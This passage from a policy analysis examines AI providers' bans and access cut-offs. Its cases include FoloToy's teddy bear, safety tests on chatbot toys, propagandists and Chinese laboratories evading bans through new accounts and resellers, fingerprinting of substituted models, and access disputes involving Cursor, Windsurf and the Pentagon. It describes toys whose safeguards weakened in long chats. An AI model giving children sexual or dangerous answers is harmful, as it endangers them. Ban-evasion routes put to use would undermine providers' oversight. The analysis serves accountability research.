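Within a few days, reporters found three different accounts of what AI the returned bear used. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month, among the models offered in the owners' portal. When the news agency AFP checked the website on 27 November, the site named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market*.

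Gizmodo and Futurism inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed this. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

PIRG suggested that FoloToy might be lying about using GPT-5.1. Landymore thought it more than possible that FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, and also said it might be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it was running an open-weight model, FoloToy's label would be wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not one.

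FoloToy might also have reached OpenAI's models through another company. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so the name doesn't identify the company whose model generated the bear's replies. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and there are also unauthorised resellers. If FoloToy used any of these routes, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had revoked FoloToy's access while the bear kept using GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was released only days before the suspension, which makes the simplest explanation, that nobody had updated the website or the portal's menu, less likely.

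An experiment could rule out several of these explanations. Someone would say an unusual sentence to the bear at a recorded time, and OpenAI would search its traffic for that sentence. If OpenAI found a match, it could identify the account that sent it. An account with only toy conversations would probably belong to FoloToy or someone acting for it, whereas one that also carried many other businesses' requests would suggest an intermediary. If OpenAI found nothing, the bear might be using an open-weight model, another company's model, or an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers. FoloToy's invoices or its server's outgoing requests could then show which.

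An outsider can run only the first half of this experiment. The bear reaches the model through FoloToy's server, so monitoring its internet connection at home reveals where that server is, but not which company the server contacts next. The portal's labels aren't independent evidence, because FoloToy writes them. Asking the bear is also unreliable, because FoloToy can instruct it to give any name. Methods for identifying a model from its answers give only probabilities.

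OpenAI, too, may not know whether a toy uses its models. PIRG's next report criticised the Smart AI Bunny, a toy from the Chinese company Alilo that was advertised as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025). It was still investigating whether the toy's traffic reached its API. A search by domain would miss a toymaker that used a contractor's account or a reseller, so OpenAI's statement about FoloToy might also cover only the accounts it recognised as FoloToy's.

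### Whether the bear improved

PIRG retested Kumma within weeks of its return. Harding reported on 12 December that the bear no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about kinks. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, a news article from the same month, reported that all the toys in a group that included FoloToy's bear had told PIRG's researchers where to find things such as plastic bags, matches and knives, but the researchers may have been describing the bear as it was before the audit.

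PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, along with six other chatbot toys. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. This happened with Alilo's bunny and a stuffed panda from GoLabs in the same tests, and both toys ended up giving sexually explicit answers.

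FoloToy was off the market for only about ten days, but it came back with a much less harmful product, so *r* in the displacement formula fell well below one. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Landymore credited most of it to replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but this relies on the portal's labels. FoloToy credited its own safeguards. It had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, so it could keep improvements to that system whichever model it used.

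OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after the report, so the effect of the suspension is almost impossible to separate from that of the publicity. Alilo, a rough comparison, also received bad press and in December 2025 promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but OpenAI is not known to have cut it off. A year later, its bunny again gave sexual advice and said where to find knives and bleach. This fits the idea that losing access pushed FoloToy to make real changes. But Kumma also drew far more attention than the bunny, and FoloToy had stopped selling all its toys, so comparing the two companies can't show which pressure worked.

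### Signing up to make a toy

In March 2026 PIRG published a test in which its researchers applied for developer access at five model providers to find out what each would ask a new customer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

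The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a simplified copy of an NBC News report, identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's extra questions didn't prevent the experiment, but this wasn't necessarily a failure to enforce its policy, since Anthropic allows products for children if the developer adds safeguards.

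The providers' age limits apply mainly to their own chatbots, and most set different rules for deployers:

| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for deployers' products | Simulated bear built |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with parental consent up to 18 | Children's products allowed; the developer must keep minors safe | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No products aimed at, or likely to be used by, under-18s | Yes |
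| Anthropic | 18 | Products for minors allowed with extra safeguards | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms lack the consumer age limit | No |
| Meta | 13 | Not reported | No |

A toymaker may sell a five-year-old a bear that runs on an OpenAI model, even though the child may not use ChatGPT. One argument for this arrangement is that a toymaker can restrict the bear to a few subjects, filter its answers and ask for parents' consent, none of which a general chatbot does by default. That argument depends on the toymaker doing these things, and nobody checked at sign-up whether it would.

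Anthropic has additional guidelines on products for minors, but NBC's reporters found that these never appeared to developers who registered as individuals instead of organisations.

PIRG also searched online shops and found more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, which would appear to break Google's terms. Sellers of other toys named Anthropic or xAI. Some of these advertising claims look doubtful. Several sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said that their toy used both OpenAI and Google. A small manufacturer might name a famous model to sell more toys.

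OpenAI replied to PIRG that it has strict policies for all developers, acts against those who violate them, and runs classifiers to help prevent its services from being used to harm minors. In December, it had explained more fully that its policies require developers to "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, as quoted by Landymore in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. Developers whose products target children must also obtain parental consent and follow relevant privacy laws. OpenAI offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, but FoloToy was free to decline OpenAI's filters.

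Either the classifiers missed Kumma's conversations, or they flagged them and OpenAI did not act before PIRG's report came out. The classifiers could plausibly have missed them, because explaining bondage is acceptable in many products for adults and a request may not show that a child is listening. If OpenAI had known from the start that FoloToy was a toymaker, it could have applied a stricter standard to the whole account.

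### Vetting before access or removal afterwards

This is the best argument for PIRG's view that providers should vet toymakers before giving them access. Cross told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. PIRG's president argues more broadly in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026) that AI companies should not hand responsibility for child safety to third parties the public knows nothing about. Removal comes only after children have had the toy, and the FoloToy case shows that outsiders may not be able to tell whether the removal has worked.

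Asking developers what they plan to build would not have caught Kumma, though. FoloToy could have answered honestly that it made children's toys and had its own moderation system, and a provider that allows such products would probably have accepted that. PIRG's testers found the fault by talking to the bear. They needed about ten minutes to get Kumma onto sexual topics and about twenty for Alilo's bunny, so a provider could have found both problems in half an hour. With only a few dozen such toys advertised, testing each one by hand would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little.

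Such testing would miss toymakers that conceal their business or buy access through someone else. It would also miss changes made after approval, which are easy when a portal lets owners switch models. A provider still needs monitoring and the power to cut a customer off in these cases. Kumma's case also counts against ranking vetting above removal, because the bear improved after a suspension and bad publicity, without any known vetting by OpenAI. PIRG has good evidence for a more modest claim, that providers neglected an easy check.

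Retailers, unlike model providers, can inspect the finished toy. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by early December Amazon had removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC had identified in their tests. Amazon says brands selling AI toys must now be pre-approved and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026).

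A retailer's ban applies whichever model a toy uses, so the maker can't avoid it by changing providers, but it can still sell elsewhere. eBay had not followed Amazon by early December, and FoloToy sells Kumma on its own website. Retailers also depend on what sellers tell them. The campaigners found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Identifying the manufacturer can be difficult too. In *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, Stan (2026) reports that an AI plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a self-harm crisis message when the BBC tested it in November 2026, and that nobody could find out who made it.

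Two American states have gone further by suspending sales of certain chatbot toys. California's four-year moratorium covers toys for children under 16 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's lasts five years, covers toys for children aged 12 and under, and starts on 22 February. If Kumma meets either law's definition of a banned toy, its better test results would not exempt it.

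## Banned users who return: new accounts, resellers and several models at once

FoloToy may have regained access to OpenAI's models through a second account or a reseller, although nobody has shown publicly that it did. Better evidence about users who persist after a ban comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports, which describe propagandists, fraudsters, hackers and rival laboratories that the two companies have removed. Most of them used ChatGPT or Claude for their own purposes and never built an application for the public. They had no customers to lose and no product to rebuild, so returning was probably easier for them than it would be for a deployer.

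API customers occasionally appear in these case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist before human workers took over. OpenAI banned one API customer and a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and estimated that the scam had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Like most of the case studies, this one doesn't cover what happened after the ban, so it is unclear whether the scammers connected their chatbot to another model.

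### Propagandists who came back

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began public threat reporting, and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It identified one of them, "Stop News", as a returning offender. Stop News is an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion, that OpenAI traced to Russia and thought a marketing company probably ran. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024, and a year later reported banning a new set of accounts that were producing material for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets.

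When the operation returned, it made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and more text, including scripts for short news videos. Some of these videos had an AI-generated newsreader, which OpenAI believes was made with another company's software. The French agency VIGINUM also found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their reports on it. The ban and the publicity may therefore have had a lasting effect on this part of the operation, even though the operators returned.

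The returning operation reached few people. In August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and its 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views each. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation from 3 to 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The change corrected the original rating, which had relied on partnerships with British websites that were probably fictional, so it is not evidence that the ban worked.

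In another case, OpenAI banned a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, used to write posts attacking the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Journalists at the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the same network still active on X after the ban, because only X could remove the X accounts.

Recognising a returning group can be difficult. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account, linked to a newly banned cluster, that had shared images also posted by an earlier network. OpenAI considered this too little to connect the cluster to that network, since separate groups can reuse the same propaganda. If the same people ran both, a count of networks would include them twice.

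### Switching models and combining them

OpenAI's clearest example of a group moving between providers is an influence operation that it named "A2Z" and disrupted in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor using details in Anthropic's public report. OpenAI called the case a striking illustration of how such actors "can hop between models", but did not say whether the group started using Claude before or after losing access to ChatGPT.

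That order matters for judging a ban's effect. An operation that depends on one model has to stop, at least briefly, while it finds another, but one that already uses several loses only the banned model's share of the work, and its staff already know how to use the others. If ChatGPT produced a fifth of a campaign's material, banning the campaign from ChatGPT would usually prevent no more than a fifth of its output. The ban could prevent more if the rest of the work depended on that fifth, as a video depends on its script.

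OpenAI reports that it increasingly finds groups using several models. Stop News used ChatGPT to write the scripts for its most elaborate videos, along with the prompts for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead with the automation, or which model it used if so.

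In the most detailed case, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon after became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. Other documents from the user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own computers.

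Much of this comes from reports that the user may have written to impress superiors. OpenAI did find posts carrying the campaign's hashtag, so the refusal did not stop the campaign. But hardly anyone saw the posts, and no YouTube video OpenAI found had more than four views, so the campaign appears to have achieved little.

OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user kept coming back for help with editing. When it banned the account, it ended that help but could no longer see what the group was doing. A provider faces this choice with any group that can use other models, since the provider may lose more information from a ban than the group loses in capability.

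Some users with access to Chinese models still prefer American ones. The two clusters that OpenAI reported in June 2026 both probably came from China, and both used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. One cluster complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI does not know why the operators chose ChatGPT over a Chinese model, but they saw some advantage in it, so a ban probably set them back at least slightly.

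### Fraudulent accounts and the copying of Claude

Laboratories that want to copy a particular model have a stronger reason to return to its provider. They use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

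In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). A still higher figure for Alibaba followed in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

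| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges attributed to it | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three laboratories |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
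| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The figures suggest that the activity grew after Anthropic wrote its letter. If both measure the same campaign in the same way, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June. But Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, which would make the growth look larger than it was.

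Banning accounts one at a time has little effect on a campaign as large as the Alibaba one, which sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. That was roughly 850 per account, so each ban removed about 0.03% of the traffic until another account took over. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

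Laboratories copying Claude want its answers in particular, so a rival's model is a poor substitute. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A companion app that loses access to Claude can switch to another model that writes well enough and may never return, but a laboratory copying Claude has to keep coming back, which gives Anthropic more chances to detect it.

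According to Anthropic, at least two of the three laboratories continued their campaigns after February. CyberScoop says the company's September report attributes later campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had already said in its February post that it had strengthened checks on some types of account and was sharing technical evidence with other AI companies.

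All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories and used its February post to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It says it identified the laboratories with high confidence, in some cases with corroboration from other companies, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders cannot check these claims without seeing the traffic.

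Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the June letter and the September figures. The Chinese government has rejected similar accusations. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had done so and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which China dismissed without addressing the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

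### The market in resold access

Resellers also serve ordinary customers who cannot afford a model's official price, lack an accepted means of payment, or live in a country where the provider doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access through its own account with the provider, does not document where it sends requests, and gets round the provider's regional restrictions. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests.

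The researchers found shadow APIs through the software that academics publish with their papers. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The team then searched for other software that used the same services and identified 17 shadow APIs in total, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the end of the study.

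This does not show how many banned users buy resold access. Many of the papers came from places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell, and the researchers may never have had an account to lose. But a deployer banned for misconduct can buy from the same shops. As with an aggregator, the provider may not notice that a banned customer has returned. If it closes the reseller's account, it also cuts off the reseller's other customers.

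### Identifying a model by its answers

A reseller's customers cannot see which model produces the answers. The reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one, so researchers have developed fingerprinting methods, which identify models from their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers, and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

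The test covered eight models at each of three shadow APIs, or 24 endpoints in all (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed because their answers most closely matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the correct model but differed from it more than usual.

Only some of the eleven failures looked like a cheap model sold as an expensive one. In four, the closest match was another developer's model. Two services' "GPT-5", for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. In another four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, which would be an unlikely way to cheat a customer. The last three involved different versions of DeepSeek's models.

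The researchers also checked LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from the same method. It raised a false alarm in 5 of 16 comparisons of a model with itself, and in 19 of 30 when the instructions and settings varied. Even at the lower rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail the check. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results are a good reason not to treat 45.83% as the share of endpoints that were fake.

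Their own method relies on obscure facts. Any good model can name a country's capital, so that question does little to tell models apart. If a question is far too hard, a model may give a different answer each time. Some questions of intermediate difficulty get the same answer from one model every time, sometimes a wrong one, and different answers from other models. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer, because the test only measures agreement with the genuine model.

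An auditor first collects such questions from the genuine model and records its answers. The auditor then asks them again to measure how often the model disagrees with itself, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate, *p*₀. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller. If *k* of *n* usable answers differ from the recorded ones, the probability of seeing at least that many differences from a model with error rate *p*₀ is

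$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

The auditor flags the endpoint when this probability is below 5%. The genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 1.3% of 224 questions differently than it had before, which gives an upper limit of about 4.4%, or ten answers, for its rate of differing answers. One reseller's version differed on 5.4%, which is close enough to pass. Another differed on 13.4%, or about 30 answers, which would almost never happen by chance.

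In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by one that was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints at six resale platforms and flagged seven, although two were near the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude, and none as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most expensive model in the main comparison, so a reseller could save the most by replacing it. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, the cheaper version failed the test on five and the more expensive version failed on one.

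A flag shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the original, and Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause requires other evidence. An endpoint that passes can also be worse than the original. All three services in Zhang's study sold a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that matched the right fingerprint, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning time to save money.

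Both methods need a claimed model to compare against. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) covers models released under a code name. One of its tests compares counts of tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. Models from the same family usually divide text in the same way, so hidden instructions should make their token counts differ by the same amount on every passage. In August 2026, token counts for an anonymous model called Ox Alpha were consistently 75 higher than those for models in the Chinese GLM family. Three unrelated models also seemed to match on short passages but not on long ones. The developer later confirmed that Ox Alpha was a GLM model.

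A banned deployer that turns to a reseller may therefore get a weaker model than it paid for, or lose its supplier when the reseller closes. Its application may also become more or less safe. When Zhang and colleagues tried to provoke harmful answers, some endpoints scored lower than the official model and others scored nearly twice as high. The factor *r* in the displacement formula could rise or fall, and the deployer may not know which.

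### What counts of bans leave out

Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026, but these figures do not show how many bans were mistaken. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or about 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But wrongly banned people may also not appeal, especially if opening another account is easier.

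The figures also count accounts rather than people, so someone who opens five accounts and loses each one adds five to the total. Even the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba between April and June would make up only about 0.2% of the half-year's bans. The nearly eightfold rise from the previous half-year could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, or the same people returning more often.

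Threat reports can't show how often banned users return either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI usually describes the accounts it bans as a "cluster" or "small set" without giving a number. The disclosures that Klyman counted in 2024, such as whether a developer gives reasons for its decisions, would not reveal returning users.

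A provider could publish the share of newly banned accounts it had linked to an earlier ban, and the typical time between the two bans. Both figures would miss people who returned undetected or moved to another provider, so they would understate how many banned users persist.

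## Disputes over terms: Cursor, Windsurf and the US Department of Defense

Providers sometimes withhold their models from customers they do not accuse of harming anyone. In 2025 Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it, and in 2026 OpenAI gave notice to Cursor because SpaceX had bought it. But in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, the department ended the relationship because Anthropic would not give up two limits on military use. None of these customers needed a false name or a reseller to carry on, since rival providers would serve them openly.

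### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so Cursor now belonged to a competitor of its main suppliers.

Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, but said it would not supply future models, so Cursor would not get Astra, which was still unreleased.

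OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, but Cursor handles a large volume of OpenAI's answers, so OpenAI had some reason to worry about a new owner that had already trained on them. But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, and had spent the past year fighting Musk in court. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

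The cut-off never took effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week, and the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their outputs can be used. If they stop SpaceX from training on those outputs, OpenAI got what it had publicly asked for.

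Cursor's users therefore lost very little. The existing OpenAI models stayed available throughout, and the main drawback was probably a wait for Astra. If the cut-off had gone ahead, users could have entered their own API keys and paid OpenAI's standard prices, though Popular AI noted that some of Cursor's features would not have worked that way.

SpaceX was in a good position to refuse OpenAI's conditions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell had put OpenAI's share of user traffic at only about 5%, and Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's own AI division, according to Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Euronext reported that within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. SpaceX still agreed to tighter terms to keep OpenAI's models. Truell's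 figure may have understated the models' value, since it described traffic before Astra. Cursor never had to show that it could manage without OpenAI, so the case is weaker evidence of easy switching than it looked in August.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf fared worse a year earlier. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company for about $3 billion, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said soon afterwards that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

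Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the model, but not enough to meet demand. It offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users enter their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, then bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

Anthropic acted on a sale that had not happened, while OpenAI waited for one to close and then gave Cursor eleven weeks. The difference probably has more to do with the two contracts than with the providers' manners. Both providers objected to the tool's owner rather than to anything the tool did, and supply resumed once the ownership or the terms had changed. By contrast, a deployer that loses its account for abuse usually has to change its product to regain access.

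### Why a rival takes the customer

A provider deciding whether to accept a customer that a rival has rejected weighs the revenue against the trouble the customer may bring. In an ownership dispute, much of that trouble concerns only the provider that refused. Anthropic did not want to supply a company expected to become part of OpenAI, but that gave Google no reason to refuse. Musk's record is more relevant to providers other than OpenAI, because a company that broke one supplier's terms might break another's. Anthropic still offered Cursor more capacity, and its existing partnership with SpaceX gave it a further reason to do so.

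An example with invented numbers shows how little one refusal may achieve. Suppose five providers could serve a customer, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The probability that all five refuse is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so the customer still finds a supplier about 41% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent. When reporters link an application to sexual images of children, every provider has the same reason to stay away, and the chance that all of them refuse rises. A quarrel over ownership or politics has the opposite effect, because each rival can win business by saying yes. Providers could close this gap by agreeing to refuse the same customers, but antitrust law limits such agreements.

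### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

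In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract.

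Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

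Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. On that description, OpenAI's limits resembled Anthropic's but stayed close to existing law, so they were easier to reconcile with a demand to allow all lawful uses. Amodei had wanted a limit on surveillance because the law lagged behind the technology.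 In an internal memo that The Information later published, he called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work.

### Whether the policy bound the department

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. Once it had supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The department was much like a company running an open-weight model under a restrictive licence, except that Anthropic could still decline to supply the next version.

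Hegseth's officials feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, as Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo. That would have been a serious risk if the military had reached Claude through an ordinary API account, which a provider can suspend within minutes. The district court found that the risk did not apply to models already installed on the department's systems, and by then the government had largely abandoned the argument.

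The Department of Defense fought over the wording of its contract with Anthropic, though it might have signed the contract and ignored it if Anthropic could not detect violations. It probably cared about the wording because a large institution with lawyers and auditors expects to follow its contracts. A usage policy may therefore restrain such a customer even when the provider cannot monitor its use, but this gives the customer good reason to negotiate the policy away before signing.

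Unlike an ordinary deployer, the department could also threaten Anthropic's sales to other customers. Anthropic told the court of appeals in Washington, D.C. that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal may also have brought in business. The court cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app ranked second in the App Store, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

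The government also found Claude hard to give up. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Anthropic's policy determined what Anthropic would sell, but had no effect on what the department could do with another company's model.

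### How the litigation stands

The government used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks to national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
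| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the law Hegseth cited did not authorize him to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company. But she accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

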